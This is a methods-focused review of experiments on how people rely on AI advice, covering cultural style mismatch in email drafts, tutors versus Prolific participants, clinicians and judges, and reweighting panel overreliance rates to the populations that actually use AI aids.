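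One draft was low-context, stating its point directly. The other was high-context, which made it more indirect, with more apologies and deference. In the low-context leave request, missing the wedding was "truly not an option for me", while the high-context version included an apology for "this selfish request". Sakai and colleagues expected the low-context style to suit Americans and the high-context style to suit Japanese people. The participants' own first emails supported this, since the Japanese ones contained significantly more high-context features per 100 words.

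GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the drafts, and Sakai and colleagues chose the scenarios where the two styles differed most. All the low-context drafts came from English prompts and all the high-context ones from Japanese prompts, so the mismatched draft was always one that a model had first written in the other language. Native speakers corrected unnatural phrases, but slightly stilted wording could still have led to some extra editing. Choosing these scenarios also exaggerates the mismatch people encounter in practice, because a Japanese user who writes to a chatbot in Japanese already tends to get a more high-context draft.

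The measure of reliance was the AI's share of the final email:

reliance = words kept from the AI draft ÷ all words in the final email

| | Draft matched to the culture | Mismatched draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 Japanese participants | 0.904 | 0.869 | 0.035 |
| 89 American participants | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.008 |

These figures cover only people who generated both drafts. The difference between the two drafts was statistically significant for the Japanese participants but not for the Americans. Someone who replaced only the bracketed names in a draft of about 100 words would score roughly 0.97, so most people changed very little.

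Culture acted here through the fit between the person and the aid, so the gap between the countries depended on the draft. Americans kept 3.3 points more than Japanese participants with the high-context draft and 7.6 points more with the low-context one. An experiment with only low-context drafts would therefore have found a national difference more than twice as large as one with only high-context drafts. A reliance experiment that uses one American-made aid in several countries could similarly exaggerate national differences if it attributes every difference in behaviour to the participants.

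Sakai and colleagues suggest that the Japanese participants edited the mismatched draft more because an email that is too blunt can offend a superior, while an overly polite one does an American little harm. But the formula may also hide some American editing. Someone who deletes 40 words of a 100-word draft and adds nothing scores 60/60, or 1, while someone who adds 20 words scores 100/120, or 0.83. The formula therefore captures the likelier Japanese correction, adding words to a blunt draft, but misses the likelier American one, deleting words from an overly apologetic draft. It is also unclear how the formula counts words in Japanese, which is written without spaces, so comparing the two drafts within each country is more reliable than comparing the countries.

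### Larger shifts without greater reliance

Sakai and colleagues also counted the high-context features in emails people wrote with and without AI. With the mismatched draft, Japanese participants' emails had 3.70 fewer features per 100 words than without AI, while Americans' emails had 4.90 more. With the matched draft, the count changed by 0.23 for Japanese participants and 0.53 for Americans. Sakai and colleagues conclude that AI influences people most when its style clashes with their own.

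A simpler explanation is that people kept nearly all of the draft, whatever its style. Suppose an American uses 4 features per 100 words, the low-context draft has 4.5 and the high-context draft has 9. If 94% of the final email comes from the draft and the rest is in the person's own style, the email will have 4.47 features with the low-context draft and 8.70 with the high-context one. The shift from the person's own style is ten times as large with the high-context draft (4.70 against 0.47), although the person relied equally on both.

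The paper's regression also suggests that the drafts almost completely replaced people's own style. For each extra feature per 100 words in someone's unaided email, the change after using AI was 0.93 lower, so only 0.07 of that difference remained in the AI-assisted email. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a single email on a different subject is a noisy measure of how someone writes. In the experiments where GPT-4o only offered to complete sentences, it wrote 42% or less of Americans' texts on average. Offering a finished draft instead of completions apparently made much more difference here than nationality did.

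### Asking for a draft and keeping it

The clearest national difference was that 96.6% of Japanese participants generated an AI draft both times, compared with 64.0% of Americans. Americans who never generated one mostly said they wanted to express themselves or doubted the quality of AI writing. Sakai and colleagues connect the gap to a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey, in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 28% of Japanese people.

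That explanation fits, but comparing two countries is not enough to test it, and nobody asked the participants how concerned they were. The Japanese participants were also heavier users of AI. Among participants who generated both drafts, 40% of the Japanese used AI writing tools very often, compared with 15% of the Americans. This difference could reflect national habits or which Japanese people join Prolific.

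Among people who used an AI draft, the Americans kept more of its text than the Japanese, but the Americans relied less on AI overall when people who declined a draft are included. If an ignored draft counts as zero, and people who generated only one draft kept as much of it as the others did, AI wrote about 86% of the average Japanese email and 68% of the average American one. In the planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, confidence in the AI predicted whether people asked for its plan, but hardly predicted how closely they copied it. National attitudes may also mainly affect whether people use AI, in which case they would matter less in experiments that show the advice to everyone.

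### Kept text and accepted errors

Keeping most of a draft, like accepting a suggested phrase, is not in itself overreliance, and these drafts were usable emails. Participants also seem to have minded the mismatch only moderately. When Sakai and colleagues asked which draft felt more natural, 49% of the Japanese participants chose the matched one and 19% the mismatched one. Among Americans, 30% chose the matched draft, 22% chose the mismatched one, and 40% found both equally natural.

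One draft did contain nearly wrong advice, apparently by accident. In the wedding scenario, the writer has to leave on Thursday evening, but the low-context draft asks for leave from Wednesday to Friday. The scenario is also confusing, since it describes the trip as three working days. Correcting the dates would change about six of the draft's 137 words and lower the reliance score by only about 0.04. A participant who caught the error would therefore get almost the same score as one who missed it, whereas an overreliance rate would put them at opposite extremes.

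## Professional tutors compared with Prolific participants

Doctors, teachers and recruiters use AI aids at work, but most experiments on reliance recruit lay people. Participants may therefore differ from an aid's users in occupation as well as country. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the same task and AI aid to 47 trained tutors and 48 Prolific participants. The tutors followed less of the wrong advice, but also rejected more of the correct advice and were less accurate overall. In a condition without AI, people also made most of the errors that the study counts as overreliance.

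### Judging a tutor's praise

Tutors learn that praise works best when it names something specific the student did and credits effort rather than talent, so "good job" is poor praise. Chen and colleagues collected 216 responses that tutors had written to an imaginary student who had just solved a maths problem. Two senior tutors labelled each response as effective or ineffective praise, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. GPT-4 matched these labels 88% of the time.

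All participants completed a short training module on effective praise, then judged 20 responses in each of five conditions, in varying order. In one condition they worked without AI. In the others they saw GPT-4's verdict alone, with a written explanation, with highlighted words, or with both. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 responses in each condition. Its first five verdicts were always right, because Chen and colleagues did not want early mistakes to discourage participants.

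There were only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when GPT-4 was wrong had given the same answer. Chen and colleagues call the share of such errors over-reliance.

| Wrong answers where GPT-4 was wrong | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and written explanation | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% |
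| Verdict, explanation and highlighted words | 71.8% | 83.9% |
| Published average (all five rows) | 66.0% | 74.4% |
| Average of the four conditions with AI | 69.6% | 79.6% |

The published averages, 66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for Prolific participants, include the condition in which participants saw no advice. Excluding that condition raises both rates and widens the gap between the groups from about eight percentage points to ten.

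### Subtracting the errors people make anyway

People who worked without AI got more than half of these responses wrong, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. GPT-4's mistakes fell on responses that people also found hard. On the responses that GPT-4 judged correctly, tutors without AI were wrong only 25.1% of the time and Prolific participants 22.3%. The effect of the wrong advice is therefore closer to this difference:

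rise due to advice = error rate with wrong advice − error rate on the same kind of items without AI

The increase in errors is 18 percentage points for tutors (69.6 − 51.6) and 26 points for Prolific participants (79.6 − 53.6). The headline rate of about 80% for Prolific participants therefore corresponds to an increase of about 26 points.

If researchers don't subtract the error rate without AI, two equal overreliance rates can reflect very different effects of the advice. Suppose two experiments report an overreliance rate of 75%. In the first, people without AI get 10% of the same items wrong, so the advice added 65 percentage points. In the second, they get 60% wrong, so the advice added only 15 points and the rate mostly reflects how hard the questions were. The same problem arises when researchers apply a panel's overreliance rate to a group that knows less about the task.

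Subtraction has a drawback of its own, since the error rate cannot rise above 100%. If people get 90% of the items wrong unaided, even advice that persuades everyone adds only ten points. An alternative is to divide the rise by the share of answers that would have been right. For tutors this gives 18.0 ÷ 48.4, or 37%, and for Prolific participants 26.0 ÷ 46.4, or 56%. In other words, wrong advice cost the tutors a little over a third of the right answers they would otherwise have given, and the Prolific participants more than half. (This assumes that wrong advice never led anyone from a wrong answer to the right one.)

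A simulation with doctors used the same kind of baseline. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 consultations with a simulated patient. The AI assistant listened to every consultation, but doctors saw its suggestions in only about half of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 40.4% where it was hidden. A study without the hidden suggestions would have reported 57% overreliance, although doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with an uncertainty range of −3 to 37 points, so it could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

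### Harder to persuade, whether the advice was right or wrong

Tutors rejected correct advice more often than Prolific participants did. The same calculation also applies to the responses that GPT-4 got right, where advice should reduce errors.

| | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers where GPT-4 was right, without AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Wrong answers where GPT-4 was right, with AI | 18.1% | 10.8% |
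| Share of wrong answers that correct advice removed | 28% | 52% |
| Share of right answers that wrong advice removed | 37% | 56% |

Neither group was more receptive to correct advice than to wrong advice, and the tutors were less receptive to both than the Prolific participants were. Chen and colleagues describe experts as sceptical or confident in their own expertise. The figures fit that description, but they contain no evidence that tutors were better at recognising GPT-4's mistakes.

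Following more advice improved accuracy here because GPT-4 was right on 80% of the responses. Averaged over all five conditions, Prolific participants judged 74.7% of responses correctly and tutors 71.2%. With AI, they scored 75.5% and 71.6%, while anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 80%. If GPT-4 had been right less than about 58% of the time, and each group had still followed correct and wrong advice at the rates seen in the study, the tutors would have been more accurate.

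The written explanation had a similar effect on both groups. Compared with conditions without one, it raised the error rate on wrong advice by about eight percentage points among tutors and four among Prolific participants, and it reduced errors on correct advice in both groups. Highlighting had no significant effect. A researcher testing only Prolific participants would therefore have reached the right conclusion about how written explanations affect tutors, but would have overstated how often tutors follow wrong advice.

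### What else separated the two groups

The tutors were 22 years old on average and none was older than 29, while the Prolific participants averaged 39 and the oldest was 73. Women made up 64% of the tutors and 42% of the Prolific group. Chen and colleagues recruited whoever was available, and they did not measure AI literacy, attitudes to AI or how often people used it. Prolific members have more experience of AI than the public, and tutors in their early twenties may too. Any of these differences could explain why the tutors were harder to persuade.

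The tutors probably had no more relevant expertise than the Prolific participants. Without AI, the tutors judged 69.6% of responses correctly and the Prolific participants 71.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The training module may have taught the Prolific participants most of what they needed. The two groups therefore differ in occupation rather than in skill at the task. The right answers are also open to some dispute, because the agreement reported between the two senior tutors implies that they labelled about one response in ten differently. Some tutors who rejected GPT-4's "correct" verdict may have had a defensible reason.

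Each condition had only four wrong verdicts, so one answer changes a person's rate by 25 points. The tutors' rates without AI had a standard deviation of 23 points, about what guessing would produce. Averaging over 47 people removes much of this noise, but the estimated rises with AI are still imprecise. The Prolific group's rise was eight points larger than the tutors', with a margin of error of roughly 11 points if people's rates with and without AI are unrelated. Comparing the two groups' errors with AI directly gives firmer evidence, since the Prolific group made significantly more errors than the tutors in three of the four conditions with AI.

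### Overrating one's own competence

If tutors were no better than the Prolific group but trusted themselves more, they would reject too much correct advice. Chen and colleagues did not ask participants how well they thought they had done, but *Knowing About Knowing* did. Its 249 Prolific participants answered difficult logic questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many they had got right.

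People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score accurately. When their initial answer was wrong and the AI's was right, overestimators switched 27% of the time and accurate estimators 58%. Overestimators were no better at resisting wrong advice.

However, the measure itself partly creates this link. Suppose two people both believe they got four questions right. One rejects correct advice several times, scores three, and is labeled an overestimator. The other accepts it, scores five, and is labeled an underestimator. Since they rated themselves identically, their labels differ because their reliance did. A better test would ask people to rate their ability before the AI gives any advice, or would score only their unaided answers.

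The study also gave some participants a tutorial that showed them their mistakes on four further questions. Overestimators then did slightly better on the next six questions (accuracy rose from 46% to 51%), while underestimators did much worse (accuracy fell from 73% to 55%). The researchers suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. But people who score unusually high or low on six questions tend to score closer to the average on the next six, with or without a tutorial. Over the whole sample, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

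### Earlier comparisons

Logg and colleagues had participants guess a stranger's weight and also studied professional forecasters. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the forecasters relied less on algorithms than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, found no such difference in a hiring task. They gave the same task to 370 students and, in a second experiment, to 242 human resources employees. Participants had 45 seconds to decide whether a CV met the criteria for a job. Some received advice that they believed came from an AI or a colleague, and this advice was wrong for a quarter of the CVs.

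| Wrong decisions | Students | Human resources employees |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| Correct advice | 27.3% | 28.6% |
| Wrong advice | 42.4% | 44.1% |

(The rows for advice combine the AI and the colleague, whose advice had similar effects.)

Wrong advice raised the students' error rate by about 11 percentage points and the employees' by about 12. Cecil and colleagues chose at random which CVs came with wrong advice, so the no-advice group's overall error rate is a fair baseline. In the tutoring experiment, the wrong advice was given on the harder items, so the baseline must be the no-advice error rate on those items alone.

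The human resources employees and the students decided equally well without advice, and their backgrounds overlapped. The employees were 27 years old on average and had about three years of experience, and half of the students had also worked in human resources. The study shows that a job title makes little difference when it doesn't come with better performance. It is weaker evidence about recruiters with 20 years of experience.

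### Doctors and judges

Medical studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare doctors with different amounts of experience rather than doctors with lay people. They tend to find that experience makes people less likely to accept AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

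The clearest numbers come from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how many mammograms each group would have misread without the AI.

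Experience can also lead doctors to reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When the two disagreed, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 65.8% of cases, senior residents in 84.0% and junior residents in 79.7%. When professors rejected it, their final answer was right in only 11 of 26 cases. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after a correct suggestion. But less experienced people do not always follow more advice. The medical students in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* accepted the most wrong advice and ignored the most correct advice.

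Two studies found little sign that specialist knowledge protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. In *AISIM*, doctors using an AI tool had 3.8 times the odds of agreeing with its wrong suggestions compared with doctors working without it. General practitioners did not differ detectably from radiologists, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large difference.

The other study comes closer to comparing professionals with lay people. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors a task that they had earlier given to anonymous internet users. They recruited the doctors on Prolific, which shows that a panel can supply professionals, although it relies on people to report their own occupation. The 105 doctors in the first experiment decided whether to treat 60 imaginary patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The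 labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered under either label. The doctors saw each outcome but still treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled barely sensitive, and they judged the drug more effective for the first group. The internet users had behaved similarly.

Because the labels were unrelated to the patients, the 33-point gap is a direct estimate of the AI's influence. Neither the doctors' general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. The disease and the drug were both invented, so medical knowledge could not help much. The finding therefore applies best to cases where a professional knows no more than anyone else, such as a new treatment.

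Researchers in law have studied professionals and lay people separately. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, reports that judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations about defendants awaiting trial followed them 70% of the time. This figure does not measure the algorithm's influence, because the judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. In another study the review describes, some of the 62 judges made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out relevant details such as violent charges. Others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. An average across all the judges would hide this difference. Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, asked 288 lay people how willing they would be to act on legal advice from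 a language model or a lawyer. Participants were more willing to act on the model's advice, but the study did not measure whether they would actually rely on it, and no lawyers took part.

### How often researchers test the intended users

Few experiments test both groups on the same task, because most researchers test only lay people, as a review by Raees and Papangelis shows. Only half of the 22 experiments they reviewed acknowledged the limits of this practice. Raees and Papangelis recommend measuring participants' expertise and self-confidence, and testing AI aids on people who do the task for a living.

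In ten of the 22 experiments, researchers also counted every final answer that matched wrong advice as overreliance, even if the participant had chosen that answer before seeing the advice. Most of them could have excluded these cases, since nearly all of the experiments collected an initial answer.

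## Estimating overreliance among the people who use AI aids

Few experiments recruit the people who will use an AI aid, so researchers usually have to use a panel to estimate how often those people overrely on it. The standard method is reweighting, in which researchers divide participants into groups, for example by experience with AI, and weight each group by its share of the aid's users instead of its share of the panel. Correcting for AI background in this way seems to change the estimate only slightly. It is less certain whether panel members rely on AI as often as other people with the same background.

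### Reweighting a panel's rate

The formula is

target rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the target population × group's reliance rate in the panel)

The estimate assumes that people in a given group rely on AI equally often inside and outside the panel. It also assumes that the panel includes every group in the target population, because the formula uses a rate for each.

The example below is illustrative because it combines numbers from studies that measured different things. The switch rates come from the curve that Horowitz and Kahn fitted to AI background in the aircraft experiment, taken at the lowest background, at the curve's peak and at the highest background. The shares come from the Sentience Institute's 2024 survey. People with no experience of AI count as having no background, people who work with AI as having high background, and everyone else as having some.

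| AI background | Switch rate | Share of the Prolific panel | Share of the national sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 16% | 48% |
| Some | 25% | 53% | 33% |
| High | 16% | 31% | 19% |

panel rate = 0.16 × 20 + 0.53 × 25 + 0.31 × 16 = 21.4%

national rate = 0.48 × 20 + 0.33 × 25 + 0.19 × 16 = 20.9%

The national sample has three times as many people without AI background as the panel, yet the two rates differ by only half a point because switching follows an inverted U, highest among people with some background. Out of every 100 people, the panel has 32 fewer without AI background, 20 more with some and 12 more with a lot. The 20 with some background switch five points more often than people without any, which adds 1.0 point to the panel's rate. The 12 with a lot switch four points less often than people without any, which subtracts 0.5 points.

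Real group averages would probably be closer together than these points on a fitted curve, making the difference even smaller. The rates also include switches to correct advice, so they are not overreliance rates.

### How large the error can be

Different shares can shift a rate only so far, whatever the groups' rates are:

largest possible shift = ½ × sum of |panel share − target share| × (highest group rate − lowest group rate)

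In the example, the shares differ by 0.32, 0.20 and 0.12, and half the sum of these differences is 0.32. This is the total variation distance that Tang and colleagues used, and it means that 32% of the panel would have to change groups to match the national sample. Moving a person to another group changes their expected rate by at most the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. That gap is nine points (25 − 16), so the overall rate can shift by at most 0.32 × 9, or 2.9 points.

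Different group shares could produce an error of 10 points only if overreliance rates differed between groups by at least 10 ÷ 0.32, or about 31 points. A 31-point difference would be enough only if both groups with AI background had the same rate, for instance 20%, compared with 51% for people with none.

Spreads of this size seem to be rare, but Spillner and colleagues found one among people shown written explanations. Wrong advice misled 73.3% of those without AI experience and 36.9% of those with it. If 16% of a panel and 48% of the national population had no experience, the overall rates would be 42.7% and 54.4%, so the panel would understate the national rate by nearly 12 points. Averaged over all the interfaces in that experiment, the spread was only eight points, and the same shares would shift the rate by 2.5 points. The 36-point gap came from an exploratory analysis, so it may be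 too high.

The shares in the example date from 2024, but newer British surveys show a similar gap between Prolific participants and the public. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 people in December 2025 using Prolific's representative option, and 92.7% had used a large language model. Of those users, 73.4% did so at least weekly, which is 68% of the whole sample. A 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which they cite, found that 58% of the British public had used one and 35% did so at least weekly.

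| | Prolific sample | British public |
|---|---|---|
| Never used a language model | 7% | 42% |
| Less than weekly | 25% | 23% |
| At least weekly | 68% | 35% |

Half the summed differences is 0.35 here, so an error of 10 points would need a spread of about 29 points. Prolific's lead in AI use also dates back to at least 2023. Four months after ChatGPT's release, 41.5% of a representative US sample from Prolific had used a language model (Draxler, Buschek and colleagues, 2023, *Gender, Age, and Technology Education Influence the Adoption and Appropriation of LLMs*). Pew Research Center's national figure for ChatGPT use in July of that year was 18%.

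Reweighting matters more when a measure rises steadily with use, because the differences between lighter and heavier users don't cancel out. Enock and Margetts asked people to rate language models from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), and the average was 56.7. Weekly users scored 18.9 points higher than other people of the same age, gender, education and politics. If 35% of the sample had been weekly users instead of 68%, the average would have been about 6 points lower, or roughly 50, which is neutral rather than mildly favourable to AI. Weekly users also had between 3.3 and 4.5 times the odds of trusting the models' information, depending on the topic. If trust steadily raised reliance, a panel would overstate the public's reliance.

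### What reweighting cannot correct

The full difference between a target population and a panel has two parts:

target rate − panel rate = effect of different shares + sum over groups of (group's share of the target × difference in the group's rate between target and panel)

The bound covers only the effect of different shares. If people outside the panel followed wrong advice 10 percentage points more often than panel members with the same AI background, the panel's rate would be 10 points too low even if its shares were correct. This could well happen, because panel members have taken part in many studies and may expect experimenters to plant errors. But they are also paid by the task, and if that makes them hurry, they could follow wrong advice more often.

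This part is a concern because measured characteristics explained almost none of the gap in attitudes between Prolific and the national sample in the Sentience Institute's survey. A more elaborate form of reweighting may not solve the problem either. Rethink Priorities based its November 2024 estimates of AI use on 1,370 people from online panels, using multilevel regression and poststratification. A regression first predicts the outcome for each type of person, for example a woman in her thirties with a degree and a middle income in Ohio, using data from similar types where the sample has few people. The researchers then weight each prediction by the number of people of that type in the population.

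Rethink Priorities estimated that 40% of US adults had used ChatGPT. A few months later, Pew Research Center found 34% with a randomly recruited sample, although use was rising. Rethink Priorities had balanced its recruitment by use of YouTube, Reddit, Facebook and TikTok, but it warns that its respondents may still be more eager than average to try new technology. Only 1.1% of them went online less than several times a week, compared with an estimated 6.1% of the population. Adjusting for age, education, income and politics apparently left some of the difference in ChatGPT use between the panel and the population. An experiment that gives the same task to a panel and a randomly recruited sample could test whether the same holds for reliance.

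Some groups are also nearly absent from panels. Only six of the 1,495 people whom Draxler and colleagues analysed had not finished high school, compared with about 11% of US adults. If the sample were weighted to match the population, each of the six would make up almost 2% of it. In an experiment with this sample and four wrong-advice trials per person, 24 answers would represent more than 25 million people.

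Weighting reduces precision even when no group is that small. In the example with three levels of AI background, each person without background would count three times and everyone else about 0.6 times. A weighted sample of 300 people would be roughly as precise as an unweighted sample of 170.

The national shares are estimates too. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pew Research Center recruits its panel by mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses. About 12% of households respond to the recruitment survey, 74% of those who respond agree to join, 40% of those who join are still active, and 87% of active members answered the February 2026 survey, for an overall response rate of 3%. Pew weights the answers by many characteristics, including how often people use the internet, and interviews some members by telephone. These methods make its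 figures much better than a volunteer panel's for estimating AI use, but people who never answer surveys could still differ from those who do.

### Who uses chatbots in 2026

All of these comparisons use the general public as the target population, but someone who never uses an AI aid cannot overrely on it. In February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots and 24% did so daily. Most non-users are unlikely to start soon, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, and only 5% thought they were highly likely to start within a year.

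Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) breaks down the answers of the same 5,119 people.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use them daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Use them for tasks at work (employed adults) | 41% | 43% | 29% | 18% |
| Use them for medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Extremely or very confident in using them | 31% | 23% | 12% | 6% |
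| Read AI summaries in search results | 72% | 68% | 59% | 38% |
| Approximate share of all adults | 20% | 33% | 24% | 23% |
| Approximate share of chatbot users | 27% | 41% | 21% | 11% |

(The last row multiplies each age group's share of adults by its rate of chatbot use and rescales the results to 100%.)

People aged 65 and over make up nearly a quarter of adults but only about 11% of chatbot users. They made up 12% of the representative Prolific sample that Tang and colleagues recruited, so that sample has too few older people for a study of the public but about the right share for a study of chatbot users.

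Education shows a similar pattern. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), the US Census Bureau asked in June 2025 whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. The share who said yes was 29.6% among people who had not finished high school, 46.1% among those with a high school diploma, 55.8% among those with some college and 74.9% among those with a bachelor's degree. Combined with the census shares for education, these figures imply that graduates make up about 43% of people in AI-using households, compared with 32% of adults and 51% of the Sentience Institute's Prolific sample. The sample therefore overrepresents graduates by 8 points relative to people in AI-using households, and by 19 points relative to all adults.

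The three groups in the reweighting example support the same conclusion. Among people with AI experience, 37% of both the Prolific participants and the national sample worked with AI, so both would have a switch rate of 21.7%. By this crude measure, the panel differs from the public mainly in how many people have used AI, and much less in the mix of experience among those who have. The British figures match less closely, because 73% of the Prolific users used AI weekly, compared with about 60% of users nationally.

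Park (2026) reports in *The Gender Gap in AI* that men and women in the United States are now about equally likely to use chatbots, but men use them more often. Frequency of use affects how much wrong advice people follow in total, because frequent users receive most of the advice. Suppose that daily users ask a chatbot for advice 30 times a month and other users 5 times. With 24% of adults using chatbots daily and 25% less often, daily users would receive 85% of all advice. An estimate of how often people follow wrong chatbot advice in practice should then give most of its weight to the overreliance rate of daily users. A panel with many frequent users would be well suited to measuring that rate.

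Outside rich countries, a smaller share of people use AI. Enock and Margetts cite a Microsoft estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI by early 2026, with uptake concentrated in middle- and high-income countries. Where few people use AI, those who do probably differ more from their compatriots, so a national sample would represent them poorly. British and American panels don't include these users.

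### Different aids have different users

The right weights depend on the aid. About 60% of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots, and they do so without having chosen an AI tool. People aged 50 and over make up about 38% of these readers and 32% of chatbot users. A study of search summaries should therefore include a larger share of older people, and of people who have never used a chatbot, than a study of ChatGPT.

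An aid for programmers has a younger and more expert audience. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 16% of users rated themselves as advanced or expert, and they were 5.8 times as likely as other users to use language models for coding. This use was also more common among men and people aged 25 to 34. The study of 542 programmers who received faulty Copilot code showed that Prolific can supply many such participants. But a sample of people who say they can program may include many who rarely do, so researchers would need to weight it by how much code participants write at work.

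Overreliance is harder to estimate among clinicians. Enock and Margetts cite a 2024 paper reporting that one in four UK doctors used AI. Doctors make up well under 1% of adults, so a general sample of 1,500 would contain only a handful, and weighting could not turn the other respondents' answers into an estimate for doctors. The target population also depends on the kind of aid. Only radiologists use a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and a hospital may require all of them to use it. A chatbot that doctors consult by choice attracts those who already like it.

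An employer who gives an aid to all staff likewise reaches people who would not have chosen it. In February 2026, 38% of employed US adults used chatbots for work. If an employer gave everyone an assistant, most of the new users might have little practice with AI, and the overreliance rate of volunteers would be a poor estimate of theirs. Researchers should then weight their results to match the workforce instead of current users.

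### Why comparisons carry over better than rates

Many experiments ask which of two interfaces leads to less overreliance. The effect of an interface is the overreliance rate with it minus the rate without it, and researchers can reweight effects in the same way as rates:

effect in the target population = sum over groups of (group's share of the target × effect in that group)

If an effect is the same size in every group, the mix of groups in a sample doesn't change the estimate of that effect. Suppose a warning lowers overreliance from 60% to 50% among people without AI experience and from 40% to 30% among everyone else. Overreliance would drop from 43.2% to 33.2% in a panel where 16% of people have no experience, and from 49.6% to 39.6% in a national sample where 48% have none. The rates in the two samples differ by more than six points, but the effect is 10 points in both.

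Social scientists have tested how often this happens by repeating survey experiments. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, examined 27 experiments that researchers had run on both a national sample and a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit. The experiments had about 100,000 responses in total. Earlier comparisons had found that the average effects in the two kinds of sample were usually close. Coppock and colleagues found that effects also differed little between subgroups, with some exceptions, which helps explain why the averages were close.

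These were survey experiments, so they are only indirect evidence about people who act on AI advice. Results from reliance experiments are mixed. A written explanation increased errors on wrong advice among both professional tutors and Prolific participants. But in the graduation experiment, its effect depended strongly on experience. The odds ratios reported by Spillner and colleagues imply that it increased overreliance by very roughly 44 points among inexperienced people and 12 points among experienced ones. The average increase would be about 17 points with a panel's shares of inexperienced and experienced people, and 27 points with national shares. A panel study would correctly show that written explanations increase overreliance, but would underestimate the increase.

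The result of a comparison can reverse from one population to another only if an interface helps some groups and harms others. Suppose that holding back the AI's suggestion for 30 seconds lowers overreliance by 10 points among chatbot users but raises it by 5 points among non-users, who perhaps grow impatient. On a panel where 15% are non-users, overreliance falls by about 8 points on average. Among all US adults, half of whom don't use chatbots, it falls by about 2 points. Among people aged 65 and over, 77% of whom don't, it rises by 1.5 points. The effect changes direction once non-users make up more than two-thirds of the population. In this example, a designer could therefore trust the panel's comparison for US adults overall, but not for an aid aimed at people aged 65 and over.

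### What a study should report

Applying the reweighting formula requires overreliance and underreliance rates for each group, along with the number of people and trials behind them. Published studies often don't report all of these. The curve by Horowitz and Kahn combines switches to correct advice with switches to wrong advice, so the example above could use only switch rates. With separate overreliance rates for people with no, some and high AI background, it would have been possible to estimate overreliance in any population where the share of each group is known.

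To find those shares, researchers should measure experience of AI with a question from a national survey, such as Pew's question on how often people use chatbots. A custom scale may describe participants more precisely, but nobody knows how the public would score on it. Researchers can ask the question at the end of the study, which avoids drawing attention to AI before the task, because half an hour with an AI aid doesn't change how often someone used chatbots before.

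Researchers need to measure AI literacy with a test that has right answers, because self-ratings hardly predict test scores. Without such a test, they also can't tell whether a group that rejects more wrong advice knows more about AI or just uses it more often. Tully and colleagues have already given their 25-item test to a representative US sample, so researchers who use it can compare their participants with the public.

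Trust has to be measured before the task, since participants who catch the AI's mistakes lower their ratings afterwards. But asking people about the AI first can change how they respond to its advice, as happened in one condition of the lie-detection experiment. Researchers could address both problems by asking about trust in a separate session a few days earlier, or by asking only a random half of the participants beforehand and checking whether their reliance differs from that of the other half.

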